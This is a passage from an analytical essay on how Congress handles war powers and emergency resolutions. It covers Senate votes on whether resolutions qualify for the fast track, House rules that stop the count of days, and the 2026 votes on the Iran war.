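The roll calls suggest that this knowledge influenced senators more than the meaning of the word did. Of the 82 senators who voted on both the Gaza and Venezuela objections, 78 switched sides. Kaine voted to uphold the objection in 2024 and against it in 2026. Risch and John Thune, who had become majority leader, did the reverse. So did Vance, who opposed the first objection as a senator and cast the deciding vote for the second as vice president. The other four senators, Collins, Murkowski, Paul and the Georgia Democrat Jon Ossoff, voted against both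 objections.

Senators' readings of "hostilities" divided neatly by party and then reversed when the presidency changed hands, which is unlikely to have happened if they were all reading the word honestly. An individual senator could still have switched sides without being inconsistent. A Democrat could think that blowing up boats is hostilities but delivering food is not, and a Republican could think that troops under fire at a pier were in hostilities but troops who had left Caracas were not. Thune was right when he cited the Gaza vote as evidence that Democrats were applying a different standard to Trump, but he had switched sides too.

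A motion to take up a resolution fails on a tie, so the 50 senators who supported Risch could have defeated Kaine's motion without Vance by voting against it. Republican leaders instead raised an objection, which needed one more vote. The most likely explanation is that Hawley and Young, who had just voted to advance the resolution, found it easier to say that it no longer qualified than to vote against it. The objection also had a more lasting effect, because Kaine could have repeated a failed motion, whereas without the fast track he would have had to get past a filibuster.

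When Republican leaders had the votes to win, they could let the Senate decide more directly. In November 2025, before the raid, Kaine thanked Thune and Schumer for scheduling a vote on discharging an earlier Venezuela resolution, S.J.Res. 90 (Congressional Record, 2025). The motion failed, 49–51. The argument that there were no hostilities against Venezuela would have been at least as strong then as after American forces attacked Caracas.

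### Should senators police the fast track?

The argument for these objections is that a fast track should cover only what Congress wrote it for. If sponsors could use it for anything involving the military, any senator could take over the floor to demand a vote on a base, an aid program or an arms shipment. McCaul made a similar argument in 2019, warning that a single member could force votes on security cooperation with more than 100 countries. Cruz's offer to trade his resolution for a vote on weapons shows that the concern has some basis.

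Someone has to decide which resolutions qualify. The Senate acted on the same principle in 2018 when it required amendments to be germane, but that vote set a general rule for later measures. Each vote on hostilities settled only one resolution and set no test for the next. After the votes on Gaza, Venezuela and Cuba, a senator drafting a resolution still cannot tell whether it will qualify without estimating how colleagues will vote.

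The defense is also weaker than it looks because a majority can stop a bad resolution without the objection. It can refuse to discharge the committee, decline to take up the measure, or vote it down. Opponents of the Gaza resolution could have done any of these with the same 48 votes, though it would have taken perhaps another few hours and put them on record in favor of keeping the pier.

Leaving the decision to the parliamentarian would remove some of the partisanship, but resolutions could lose their fast track without any senator having to vote on the question, as H.J.Res. 37 and H.Con.Res. 83 did in 2019 and 2020. A better trigger would be an event that is easy to verify, such as the required 48-hour report to Congress. Risch himself said Trump had sent one. If that report had opened the fast track for a fixed period, Kaine's resolution would have qualified regardless of Rubio's letter.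 Risch noted, with some regret, that the law does not require a report when hostilities end. The administration can now declare them over when a vote is approaching. However, if the fast track depended on reports alone, a President could avoid the vote by not reporting.

### What senators put on record

Senators still take a roll-call vote on an objection that a resolution does not qualify, and both sides usually treat the result as a vote on the military operation. After the Cuba vote, Sen. Angela Alsobrooks's office (2026) described the Maryland Democrat's vote against the objection as part of her opposition to an unauthorized war. News4JAX's *Senate rejects attempt to end Trump's blockade of Cuba* (2026) reported that Republicans had rejected the legislation itself.

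That shorthand describes the effect fairly, but it can misstate what individual senators supported. Moran voted against the Gaza objection and then cautioned against resolutions like the one he had helped to defend. Young could say that he was judging procedure. People can also misread the vote itself. Jewish Insider's *Senate votes down Cruz's war powers resolution that would have halted Gaza* (2024) reported that the resolution failed "by a 48-46 vote" because absences had kept it short of the 51 votes it needed, but the 48 were the senators who wanted to block it.

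The difference may also matter legally. An article in Lawfare notes that under the executive branch's own legal arguments, the President's power to use force is weaker when Congress opposes him, even if its opposition never becomes law. Some courts have suggested that such opposition would make them more willing to hear a dispute over war powers. A vote to pass a resolution is evidence of opposition, even if the President vetoes the resolution. When the Senate upholds an objection, it formally decides only that the resolution does not qualify, so the President's lawyers can say that the Senate never opposed the operation.

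## House rules that stop the count of days

House leaders can also avoid a vote by changing how the House counts days. Under a fast track, members can move to discharge a committee only after its time has run out. If the House decides that certain days do not count, the procedure stays in force but never produces a vote. Such a provision has much the same effect as the 2018 rules that switched off section 7 for Yemen, though it is easier to overlook.

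The House now stops the count of days for war powers resolutions whenever the Speaker declares a recess. In 2025 it also stopped the count for months at a time on resolutions that would have undone President Trump's tariffs. In 2008 a Democratic majority removed the deadline altogether for a trade agreement with Colombia.

### District work periods

Before each long "district work period", when members are away from Washington, the House used to adopt a separate resolution with instructions for running the chamber in their absence. The instructions for March 2020 stopped the count of days for a calendar of widely supported bills but not for war powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Proceedings in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025).

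In January 2021, the U.S. House of Representatives, under a Democratic majority, adopted rules that excluded every day from January 3 through January 28 from the count under section 7 of the War Powers Resolution. In January 2023, a Republican majority gave the Speaker the power to designate periods when days would not count, for the rest of that Congress. Hudiburg (2023), in *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Proceedings in the 118th Congress (2023-2024)*, notes that the House therefore no longer had to adopt a resolution before each recess.

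In January 2025 the House moved this power into its standing rules, as clause 13 of Rule I. Under the text that the U.S. House of Representatives adopted, no day during a designated period is "a calendar day for purposes of section 7". The official summary in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Adopting the Rules for the 119th Congress* (2024) lists the change among "long-standing" orders, although the Speaker had held the power for only two years. This provision, which slows war powers resolutions, is now more permanent than the ban on tabling war powers discharge motions, which protects the resolutions but is still only a temporary order.

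The Speaker can stop the count just by sending the House a letter designating the days. On October 10, 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson designated October 14 through October 19 in a single sentence, printed in the Congressional Record (2025). He gave no reason, and the rule does not require one.

The effect is clearer with a longer recess. Suppose a member introduces a resolution on July 20, it goes to the Foreign Affairs Committee the same day, and the Speaker designates July 25 through September 7 as a district work period. In the table, July 21 is day 1.

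| Point in the count | If every day counts | With the recess excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Day 4 | July 24 | July 24 |
| Day 5 | July 25 | September 8 |
| Day 15, the committee's last day to report | August 4 | September 18 |
| First day for a motion to discharge | August 5 | September 19 |

The committee's 15 days become 60. The President's 60-day limit keeps running, because clause 13 changes only the section 7 count. If the President had reported the operation to Congress on July 20, that limit would also expire on September 18, before any member could move to discharge the resolution.

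The rule itself causes only part of the delay shown in the table. Without it, the committee's time would run out on August 4, but the House would not be voting then, so supporters would still have to wait until members returned on September 8. The rule adds 11 days to that wait. There is also a reasonable case for the rule, since a committee can do little with a resolution while its members are in their districts, and the rule applies equally to every war.

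The delay matters more near the end of a Congress. Suppose a member introduced a resolution on November 18, a designated recess ran from November 20 through November 30, and the House held its last votes of the Congress on December 11. If every day counted, supporters could move to discharge the committee on December 4. With the recess excluded, they would have to wait until December 15, four days after the last votes, and the resolution would die without a vote.

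The Speaker also has a good deal of control over how long the House is away. The House held no votes from September 20 until November 12, 2025, during a dispute over government funding. A Speaker who covered a gap like that with a series of letters could stop the count for more than seven weeks. The House's brief sessions during a recess would not restart the count. Members can introduce resolutions at those sessions, as Hudiburg explains, but the committee's 15 days would not begin until the recess ended.

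### Colombia, 2008

The fast track for trade agreements mainly serves the President. Foreign governments are reluctant to make their final concessions if Congress can later amend the deal or ignore it, so the law guarantees a vote without amendments. Under the law that applied in 2008, House committees had 45 session days to report a bill to implement an agreement, and the House then had 15 more session days to vote on it.

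President George W. Bush sent Congress the trade agreement with Colombia on April 8, 2008, although House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had not agreed to the timing. Two days later the House adopted H.Res. 1092 by 224 votes to 195, largely along party lines. For the Colombia bill alone, the resolution removed the deadlines and the privileged motion to take up the bill. It kept the ban on amendments. The House could still approve the agreement as negotiated, but only when its leaders chose to bring it up.

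Pelosi argued that Bush had broken with custom by submitting the agreement before he and congressional leaders had settled when to consider it. She wanted Congress to address American families' economic worries first, and she warned that the House would probably reject the agreement if it voted right away. Many Democrats and labor unions also opposed it because of the killings of trade unionists in Colombia.

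The Bush administration replied that it had consulted Congress at length and that Pelosi was changing the rules midway through the process. It warned that other countries would be less willing to negotiate if the House could withdraw the promise of a vote after they had signed. This was a serious objection, because Colombia had made concessions on the understanding that Congress would vote. But the promise had always been less firm than the administration suggested, because the trade law itself acknowledged that either chamber could change the procedure.

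The House did not vote on the agreement in that Congress. In 2011 the Obama administration and Colombia agreed on a plan to protect workers and union members, and President Obama then submitted a new bill. In October 2011 the House, by then under Republican control, passed it 262–167, and the Senate passed it 66–33. The agreement took effect in May 2012. The suspension had helped delay it by more than three years, though Democrats who wanted stronger labor protections could reasonably say the delay had achieved something.

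### Emergencies and tariffs

In 2025 the House stopped the count of days under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a related law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which gives the President extra powers over trade and finance during a national emergency. If Congress ended the emergency, the tariffs that depended on it would lose their legal basis.

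Congress modeled the emergencies fast track on section 7, with the same 15 days for the committee and three days for the floor. The emergencies fast track also used concurrent resolutions at first, but in 1985, after *INS v. Chadha*, Congress replaced them with joint resolutions and kept the fast track in both chambers. The Senate had proposed essentially the same change for war powers in 1983, but Congress did not adopt it. A House member can therefore force a vote on a measure that would end an emergency by law, and if the Senate passes one first, the House faces a deadline to act on it.

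The President can still veto the measure, as Trump did in 2019 when both chambers voted to end his emergency on the southern border. By February 2025, Congress had enacted only one of the 16 such resolutions introduced, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). That resolution ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023.

The law requires each chamber to "meet to consider a vote" every six months, which Congress has treated as an opportunity for members to seek a vote. Critics of the 2025 rules often describe the law as requiring the vote itself, and Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026) calls the requirement "unambiguous". The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or its committees meeting to discuss ending an emergency between late 1980 and 2005. The 2025 rules therefore took away members' power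 to demand a vote but did not interrupt a regular series of votes.

### March to September 2025

Trump declared emergencies on February 1, 2025, as the basis for tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. On March 6 Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced resolutions to end the emergencies behind the Canadian and Mexican tariffs. The committee had until March 21 to report them, and the House would then have had to vote within three days.

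On March 11 the House voted 216–214 to adopt H.Res. 211, a special rule for a bill to keep the government open past that Friday. Section 4 said that "each day for the remainder of the first session" "shall not constitute a calendar day" for a resolution ending an emergency declared on February 1. The National Taxpayers Union, which opposes the tariffs, quotes the full sentence in *When Is a Calendar Day Not a Calendar Day*. The count on Meeks's resolutions stopped after less than a week and could not resume until January 3, 2026.

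Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) reported that the Rules Committee had "slipped in" the provision. Its text mentions neither tariffs nor a vote. To understand it, a reader had to know that the tariffs rested on an emergency, that members could force a vote on ending that emergency, and that their right to do so depended on a count of calendar days. Wake Up To Politics' *House quietly ducks Trump tariff* asked Kacper Surdy, who follows congressional procedure closely, about the motive. He called such wording "a roundabout way of disapplying an inconvenient rule" and noted that Congress has long been creative with time, once turning back the clock in the chamber. He also offered a "cynical view" that the phrasing makes it harder for outsiders to work out what the House is doing.

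The cynical view is hard to dismiss because the House could have used plain words. It did so in February 2019, when a Democratic majority adopted a rule that the fast track "shall not apply" to further resolutions on Trump's border emergency. That rule also brought a resolution on the emergency to the floor, while the 2025 rule offered no vote.

Republican leaders could also have stopped Meeks by tabling his discharge motion, because the House's ban on tabling such motions covers only war powers. In 2005 the House tabled a motion to discharge an emergency resolution. But tabling takes a vote, which opponents would have presented as a vote for the tariffs. Republicans had a narrow majority and some had privately expressed doubts about the tariffs, so a few defections could have defeated the leadership.

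The House repeated the device twice that year:

| Special rule | Days that would not count | Emergency declared | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 11, 2025 | Rest of the 2025 session | February 1, over Canada, Mexico and China | 216–214 |
| April 9, 2025 | April 9 to September 30, 2025 | April 2, for tariffs on most countries | 216–215 |
| September 16, 2025 | September 16, 2025, to March 31, 2026 | July 30, over Brazil | 213–211 |

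The April provision was part of the rule for the Republican budget plan. The National Taxpayers Union's *Congress Should Not Redefine Calendar Day to Avoid Tariff Vote* reproduces its wording, which was nearly the same as in March but gave two dates. Reason reported at the time that the September rule, H.Res. 707, followed the same pattern.

These provisions also covered resolutions from the Senate. According to a letter of complaint to the Speaker, published by Sen. Kaine's office, the House had refused to act on a resolution to end the Canada emergency after the Senate passed it. The deadline in the emergencies law is supposed to prevent this, but the House had stopped counting days toward it.

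House members who objected could do little in the meantime. On April 8, Timothy Kennedy, a New York Democrat, proposed making the days covered by H. Res. 211 count again. His resolution, *H. Res. 304* (2025), went to the Rules Committee, which had written the provision he wanted to undo.

### How the block ended

Kevin Kiley, a California Republican who voted against the September rule, later told the House that there had been enough votes to defeat it until party leaders went into "a huddle" with some of the opponents. The leaders won the vote by promising a shorter block. After the rule passed, another rule moved the end date from March 31 to January 30, according to Kiley's account in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Calendar Days* (2026).

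House leaders then tried to extend the suspension. The last provision of a special rule that came to the floor on February 10, 2026, would have stopped the count of days for several of the emergencies from that day through July 31. Kiley said he was "pretty surprised" because he had understood that the suspension was agreed to end in January. The House rejected the rule, 214–217, with Kiley and two other Republicans joining the Democrats.

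Kiley's explanation is relevant to the Yemen votes of 2018, when party loyalty helped pass rules that some members disliked. He said he accepted the norm that members of the majority vote for their party's rules, because the House cannot work otherwise. But he made an exception when leaders used a rule to change policy, and he thought this rule would "legislate a fiction that a day is not a day". Most Republicans still voted for it, but their majority was so small that three defections were enough to defeat it.

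The next day, the House passed the resolution to end the Canada emergency, 219–211, with six Republicans in favor. Kiley, one of the six, said he had listened to the debate with an open mind. The Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee had argued that the tariffs were working, because Canada had spent $1.2 billion on border enforcement and far less fentanyl was crossing. Kiley concluded that if so, the emergency was over. He added that he would judge any vote on another country by its own facts. The day-count provisions had prevented this kind of case-by-case decision for almost a year, because they applied to all the resolutions on an emergency regardless of the evidence.

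The vote alone did not end the tariffs, because the Senate still had to act and Trump could veto the resolution. Nine days later the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the 1977 law does not authorize tariffs. For most of the time the tariffs were in effect, House members could not force a vote on the emergencies used to justify them.

### Why the end date matters

The three cases differ most in how openly the House acted and in what it took to end the suspension.

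| | District work periods | Colombia | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority party | Democratic in 2021, Republican since 2023 | Democratic | Republican |
| Length | Each designated recess | Rest of that Congress, almost nine months | Almost 11 months, in overlapping periods |
| How the House acted | Its general rules, then a letter from the Speaker | A resolution on Colombia alone | Provisions in special rules for other business |
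| How it ended | Still in force | The bill died; Congress approved a new one in 2011 | The House rejected an extension |

The Colombia resolution was the most open of the three. A vote for it did not also keep the government running or pass a budget, and its title named the agreement. It also weakened the procedure the most, because it removed the deadline and set no date for restoring it. The recess rule affects any one resolution the least, but the House never votes on its use.

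Both parties have used these devices when it suited them. In 2008 Democrats defended the House's right to control its own schedule when President Bush, a Republican, wanted a vote. In 2025 Republicans used the same right to spare President Trump, a member of their own party, from one. The cases are not quite equivalent, because Bush's proposal needed Congress's approval to take effect, so inaction left the law unchanged. Trump's tariffs were already in force and continued for as long as the House did nothing.

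A day-count provision needs a majority to start it and another to extend it, but a majority that changes its mind in between can do little about it. As Kennedy's proposal showed, a member who voted for H.Res. 211 in March 2025 and regretted it by April could not demand another vote. Either the leaders would have had to bring up a change, or 218 members would have had to sign a discharge petition. The shorter end date that Kiley and his allies obtained in the fall therefore mattered more than it may have seemed, because it forced the leaders to seek another vote when they no longer had enough votes to win.

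The 2018 rule on Yemen gave its opponents no such opportunity, because it lasted until the Congress ended. The rule on district work periods, clause 13, is even more secure, because each new House normally readopts the previous standing rules with a few amendments, in a single resolution that members of the majority seldom oppose. Unless someone removes the clause, the House that convenes in January 2027 will adopt it again.

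## Iran, 2026: a cancelled vote and the first resolution adopted by both chambers

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Congress had not authorized the war, and over the next five months members of both chambers repeatedly forced votes on it. House leaders agreed to terms for the votes rather than suspend section 7, which the House had done for Iran in 2020. When they were about to lose a vote in May, they postponed it for almost two weeks. The House then adopted the resolution, H.Con.Res. 86. The Senate followed in June, making it the first section 5(c) resolution adopted by both chambers.

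### From defeat to a tie

Opponents of the war lost every vote until the middle of May. Anderson counts seven joint resolutions that failed in the Senate, mostly along party lines. The House rejected three concurrent resolutions. (Anderson's count for the House is two, but CBS News' *House votes to rein in Trump on Iran* (2026) gives three, and Gregory Meeks told the House on May 20 that it was about to vote for the fourth time.)

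| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 14 | House | H.Con.Res. 40 and one other | Adoption | Both failed |
| Before May 19 | Senate | Seven joint resolutions | Procedural motions | All failed |
| May 14 | House | H.Con.Res. 75 | Adoption | Failed on a tie, 212–212 |
| May 19 | Senate | S.J.Res. 185 | Discharge | Agreed to, 50–47 |
| May 21 | House | H.Con.Res. 86 | Adoption | Vote postponed |
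| June 3 | House | H.Con.Res. 86 | Adoption | Adopted, 215–208 |
| June 23 | Senate | H.Con.Res. 86 | Adoption | Adopted, 50–48 |
| July 23 | House | H.Con.Res. 89 | Adoption | Adopted, 214–208 |

Both chambers held these votes largely by agreement. In the Senate, for example, senators agreed to vote at 11:30 a.m. on May 13 if Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, moved to discharge S.J.Res. 163, according to the Congressional Record (2026). In the House, members agreed by unanimous consent that the chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee could call up H.Con.Res. 75 at any time, for one hour of debate with no amendments. They later agreed to the same terms for H.Con.Res. 86.

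The chairman, Brian Mast, was a Florida Republican who supported the war, so these agreements let an opponent of the resolutions choose the day. He could not delay indefinitely, because the agreements left section 7 in place. Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, had introduced H.Con.Res. 86 on April 20. If every calendar day counted, the committee's 15 days ended on May 5, and Meeks could have moved to discharge the resolution at any time after that.

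H.Con.Res. 75, sponsored by Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, would have required American involvement to end within 30 days unless Congress authorized it. Three Republicans voted for it on May 14: Tom Barrett of Michigan, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Thomas Massie of Kentucky. Jared Golden of Maine was the only Democrat to vote against it. The vote was a tie, which defeats a measure in the House, so the resolution would have passed with his support. Golden then announced that he would support the next such resolution.

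Five days later the Senate voted to discharge S.J.Res. 185. Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican who had opposed the earlier measures, voted for the motion with three other Republicans and 46 Democrats, according to NTD's *House Republicans Pull Scheduled Vote on Iran War Powers Resolution*. If the three absent Republicans had all voted no, the motion would have failed on a 50–50 tie.

### A five-minute vote that lasted almost an hour

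The House debated H.Con.Res. 86 on May 20, which directed the President to remove American forces from hostilities against Iran. It made an exception for forces needed to defend the United States, an ally or a partner from imminent attack, as long as the President kept to the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution.

Mast argued that there was nothing to stop, because a ceasefire had held since early April and about as many American troops were in the region as usual. He also quoted a passage in the previous week's resolution that described Iran's wish to attack the United States, and asked how Democrats could have voted for it and still deny that the threat was imminent. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, answered that Iran had not been about to attack, which is what "imminent" means.

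Meeks complained that the Foreign Affairs Committee had not held a single public hearing on the war. If Republicans thought it was justified, he said, they should bring up a measure to authorize it.

At the end of the hour, the presiding officer held a voice vote and announced that the noes appeared to have won. Meeks demanded the yeas and nays, and the presiding officer postponed the roll call, as the House does with many votes so that members can cast several in a row.

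The dispute came the next afternoon. According to the Congressional Record, the presiding officer announced a 15-minute vote on a bill about the site of a women's history museum, to be followed by five-minute votes, the first on passing the bill and the second on H.Con.Res. 86. The 15-minute vote ended at 5:01 p.m., and the five-minute vote on passing the museum bill ended at 5:59.

Leaders of both parties spent much of that time talking on the House floor while Democrats shouted for the vote to close, according to Jewish Insider's *House Republicans delay Iran war powers vote, ahead of potential passage* (2026). Attendance explains the delay. Eight Republicans and two Democrats missed the museum vote, leaving 210 members from each side in the chamber. If Golden had voted as he promised, and Barrett and Fitzpatrick had voted as they did the week before, the resolution would have passed 212–208.

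When the museum vote finally closed, Jim McGovern asked what had happened to the Iran resolution. The presiding officer told him to ask his own party's leaders about the schedule. McGovern asked whether Republicans were pulling the resolution because the public was tired of the war, and accused them, in coarser terms, of lacking the courage to vote. The presiding officer replied that he was "prepared to move on to the next question" and called a vote on a veterans bill.

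Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, said afterward that some absent members had wanted their votes on the resolution recorded. Meeks said Republicans had postponed the vote because they knew they would lose.

Both explanations are true. With all 430 members present, and only the three Republicans from the previous week crossing over, the vote would have been another tie, 215–215, and the resolution would have failed. One can reasonably argue that a decision about a war should not depend on who has left for a holiday weekend, but the leaders did not apply that principle to the museum bill, which failed that evening with the same ten members missing, or to the other bills in the series. Two days earlier, absences had helped opponents of the war in the Senate, where nobody could call the vote off.

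### Why leaders could delay the vote but not prevent it

Accounts differ on when House leaders cancelled the vote. Corbett (2026), in *‘They were afraid It would pass’*, describes cancellations on both Wednesday and Thursday, while Anderson dates the postponement to Wednesday, May 20. The Congressional Record shows an ordinary postponement on Wednesday, right after the debate. On Thursday the leaders skipped a vote that the presiding officer had already announced.

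The presiding officer cited clause 8 of Rule XX on Wednesday. That clause lets the Speaker postpone a roll call on certain questions, including adopting a concurrent resolution, for up to two additional legislative days. The Speaker does not need a vote of the House or have to give a reason. Fitzpatrick, who had been ready to vote for the resolution, told a reporter that his leaders were "claiming they have two more days to bring it".

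The two legislative days lasted until June because the House was leaving for its Memorial Day recess. The House met briefly on May 26, which the Clerk of the House (2026) lists as a legislative day, so by a simple count the time should have run out during the recess. The leaders seem to have counted only May 21 and June 2, the days on either side of the recess. On June 2, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, asked for unanimous consent to postpone the vote to June 3 "notwithstanding clause 8 of rule XX", according to FastDemocracy's *Directing the President, pursuant to section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution* (2026). He would not have needed those words if the clause had still allowed the delay. No one objected, though any supporter of the resolution could have objected and insisted on a vote that day.

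Section 7's three-day limit would not have helped Meeks much, even if it still applied after the House agreed to other terms. The House adjourned on May 26 under clause 13 of Rule I, the standing rule on district work periods. That rule also stops the section 7 count. If the designated recess ran from May 22 through June 1, June 3 was the third day.

Leaders had few ways to make the delay permanent. The agreement of May 20 ruled out any motion between the debate and the vote, so opponents could not table the resolution, amend it or send it back to committee. The remaining option was a special rule removing the resolution from the floor, as the House had done with Yemen in 2018, but that required a majority. Republicans held 218 of the 430 filled seats, so three defections could have defeated the rule if every member voted, and three Republicans had just voted to end the war. In February,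 three defections had defeated a rule that would have extended the block on tariff votes.

Meeks therefore had good reason to predict, in a statement published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, that Republicans "will have no choice but to take this vote" when they returned.

### The House vote on June 3

The House adopted H.Con.Res. 86 on June 3, by 215 votes to 208. Barrett, Fitzpatrick and Massie voted for it again, and Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, joined them. Golden voted as he had promised.

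The delay improved Republican attendance only slightly, from eight absences to six. Six of the eight Republicans who had missed the museum vote were back, and all except Massie voted against the resolution. The six who did not vote were Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, who had been away for more than two months because of a health condition; Andy Ogles of Tennessee; and four who had been present on May 21.

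The resolution would have passed 215–214 on June 3 even if all six absentees had voted no. Absences would have decided the result on May 21, but they no longer did because Davidson, who had not been among the three Republicans in favor in May, voted yes.

### How the Senate reached a final vote

The Senate received the resolution on June 4 and sent it to the Foreign Relations Committee, where three earlier House resolutions under section 5(c) had stalled. Anderson, writing on June 8, thought this one had a better chance because it used the same verb as the law, "remove". The Iraq resolution of 2014 and the Iran resolution of 2020 had apparently stalled over their wording.

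Sponsors seem to have learned from this. One earlier Iran resolution of 2026 directed the President to "terminate the use of" American forces, while H.Con.Res. 75 directed him to "remove the use of" them. The odd phrase is most likely an attempt to fit the right verb, "remove," into an old sentence.

Anderson still saw a risk because Section 7 gives senators no privileged motion if the committee does nothing. They might have had to move to take up the resolution under the ordinary rules, and opponents could have filibustered that motion.

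The problem did not arise. The Senate voted on adoption on June 23 without any earlier procedural votes, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate approves House-passed Iran war powers resolution in largely symbolic move* (2026). This fits the reading that a resolution leaves the committee automatically and becomes pending business. It is also the best evidence so far that section 7 can work in the second chamber.

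Whether the Senate met the deadline depends on how the days are counted. If June 5 was day 1, the committee's time ended on June 19 and the three days for a vote ended on June 22, so the June 23 vote was a day late. If the resolution became pending on June 20 and the Senate had 72 hours from then, the vote was just in time. Section 7 sets no penalty for lateness, so being late would not affect the result.

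The vote was 50–48. Cassidy, Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and Rand Paul were the Republicans in favor, and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania was the only Democrat against. Two Republicans were absent, according to Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026). Mitch McConnell was in the hospital, and Dave McCormick was traveling with President Trump. If both had voted no, the resolution would have failed on a tie.

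H.Con.Res. 86 needed only one majority vote, which took place on a day when two opponents were absent. A joint resolution would have been harder to pass this way because its supporters must usually win three separate votes, so opponents who miss one can return for the next. S.J.Res. 185 had cleared only the first of these and lacked the votes to go further at full attendance.

### Whether the President had to comply

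A White House official told ABC News that the vote had "no significance" and was the result of "Republican absences" (*Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026). The official added that there were no hostilities to end, because they had terminated with the ceasefire on April 7.

The point about absences is correct for the Senate but not for the House. The point about the ceasefire resembles the objection Republican senators raised over Venezuela in January. The ceasefire point was stronger in June than a few weeks later, but even in May Trump had said he was an hour away from ordering another strike.

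Meeks said the resolution was binding under the War Powers Resolution and promised to explore "all legal avenues" to enforce it. Most lawyers disagree that it is binding, because of *INS v. Chadha*.

Anderson takes a position between these two. He accepts that the resolution lacks the force of law but argues that it can still affect how courts and government lawyers judge the war. Executive branch lawyers say a President may use force without Congress if the operation serves important national interests and is not large or long enough to count as a "war". They base this partly on history, since Presidents have often used force alone and Congress has mostly let them. They have cited simple and concurrent resolutions as evidence of that acceptance. Anderson reasons that a resolution opposing a war should therefore count as evidence that Congress does not accept it.

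The same reasoning appears in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 Supreme Court ruling against President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has approved his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's will. Jackson included Congress's "implied" will, so its opposition might count even if it has not been enacted into law.

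A resolution could also make judges more willing to hear a case. Courts usually avoid war powers disputes, but some have suggested they would rule if Congress and the President reached a "constitutional impasse". In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), Justice Lewis Powell thought a dispute over ending a treaty was not ready for the courts, partly because the Senate had never adopted a resolution objecting to what the President did.

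This argument for treating the resolution as evidence is sound, but the evidence has limits. The executive branch also relies on powers it finds in the Constitution's text, and it sometimes claims that even a statute could not restrict the President when he acts in self-defense. H.Con.Res. 86 exempts defense against imminent attack, so the administration could argue that particular strikes fall within the exception.

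Anderson suggested that senators could strengthen the resolution by amending it. They might have added a finding that the war had broken the 60-day limit, created a fast track for cutting off its funding, or authorized Congress to sue. The Senate adopted the House text unchanged, which avoided another vote in the House, where the majority was just as thin. Findings can also give opponents something to attack, as Mast's use of the language in the earlier resolution shows.

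### Renewed fighting and a plan to sue

The ceasefire did not last. The administration announced a memorandum of understanding with Iran in June, but Trump declared it over less than a month later. On July 10 he notified Congress that fighting had resumed. By July 23 American forces had struck Iran on 12 consecutive nights, and four American service members had died in the region within a few days, according to Roll Call's *Resolution calling on Trump to end Iran war approved in House* (2026).

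That morning the House adopted another resolution, H.Con.Res. 89, by 214 votes to 208. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, sponsored it, and the same four Republicans supported it. The administration could object that H.Con.Res. 86 concerned fighting that had ended in April, but that objection would not apply to H.Con.Res. 89, which the House adopted during the new round of strikes.

The Senate planned to vote later that morning on a joint resolution, S.J.Res. 180, but House Democrats could not force a vote on it even if the Senate passed it.

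Meeks announced H.Res. 1456, a House resolution that would allow him to sue to enforce H.Con.Res. 86. He said he would try to force a vote on H.Res. 1456 after the summer recess, but section 7 does not guarantee one. As a simple resolution, it does not need Senate approval, but it lapses unless the House adopts it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

The authorization matters because courts generally dismiss suits by individual members over a loss of legislative power. Anderson notes that the Supreme Court has suggested a chamber may be able to sue where its members cannot. A suit would also be risky for Congress, because no court has ruled on section 5(c) and members can still claim that it binds the President. They could no longer claim this if the House sued and lost on that point.

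### Whether repeated votes changed minds

Section 7 does not limit how many resolutions members can introduce, and opponents of the war took advantage of this. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, described the Senate votes as "chipping away" week after week. Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat, said one goal was to hold colleagues accountable by "not allowing them to hide".

Supporters of the resolutions gained ground, but few members changed sides. Between the tie on May 14 and the House's adoption of H.Con.Res. 86 on June 3, the known additional votes in favor came from Golden and Davidson. In the Senate, supporters won their first vote because Cassidy switched sides and three Republicans were absent.

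Members faced other pressures too. The 60-day limit had passed, which Fitzpatrick gave as his reason for supporting the resolution, and gasoline cost more than $4.50 a gallon. Anderson also points to the success of challengers Trump had backed against sitting Republicans. Legislators who have already lost a primary have less to fear from voting against their party's leader. Massie had just lost his, and Himes told the House that Cassidy, too, was "gone" after crossing the President.

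The repeated votes gave members who had changed their minds an early chance to act on it, though it is hard to credit the repetition itself with persuading anyone. Golden, for example, could announce his switch and expect another vote within days. If Democrats could have forced only one vote on the war, they would probably have used it in March and lost.

Republicans argued that the votes did harm. Randy Fine of Florida told the House that each one prolonged the war by giving Iran hope that America would give up. Erik Sperling of the advocacy group Just Foreign Policy suggested instead that losing a vote would give Trump political cover to make a deal. The administration announced an understanding with Iran in the same month that Congress adopted the resolution, but the fighting resumed the following month, so these events do not show who was right.

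## Bills that would end the President's authority if Congress does not vote

By late July 2026 the House had voted twice and the Senate once to end the Iran war, but American forces were still bombing. In 2018 the House never voted on Yemen. Both operations continued by default, and their opponents needed Congress to act to stop them. Several bills would reverse that default with a lapse rule, which ends the President's authority on a fixed date unless Congress has enacted approval.

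The War Powers Resolution of 1973 already sets a 60-day limit on military action that Congress has not authorized, but the limit is weak. The clock normally starts with a report that presidents avoid sending, the law does not define "hostilities", and a President who continues past the deadline faces no particular consequence. The reform bills are mostly attempts to fix these defects.

### The two bills of 2021

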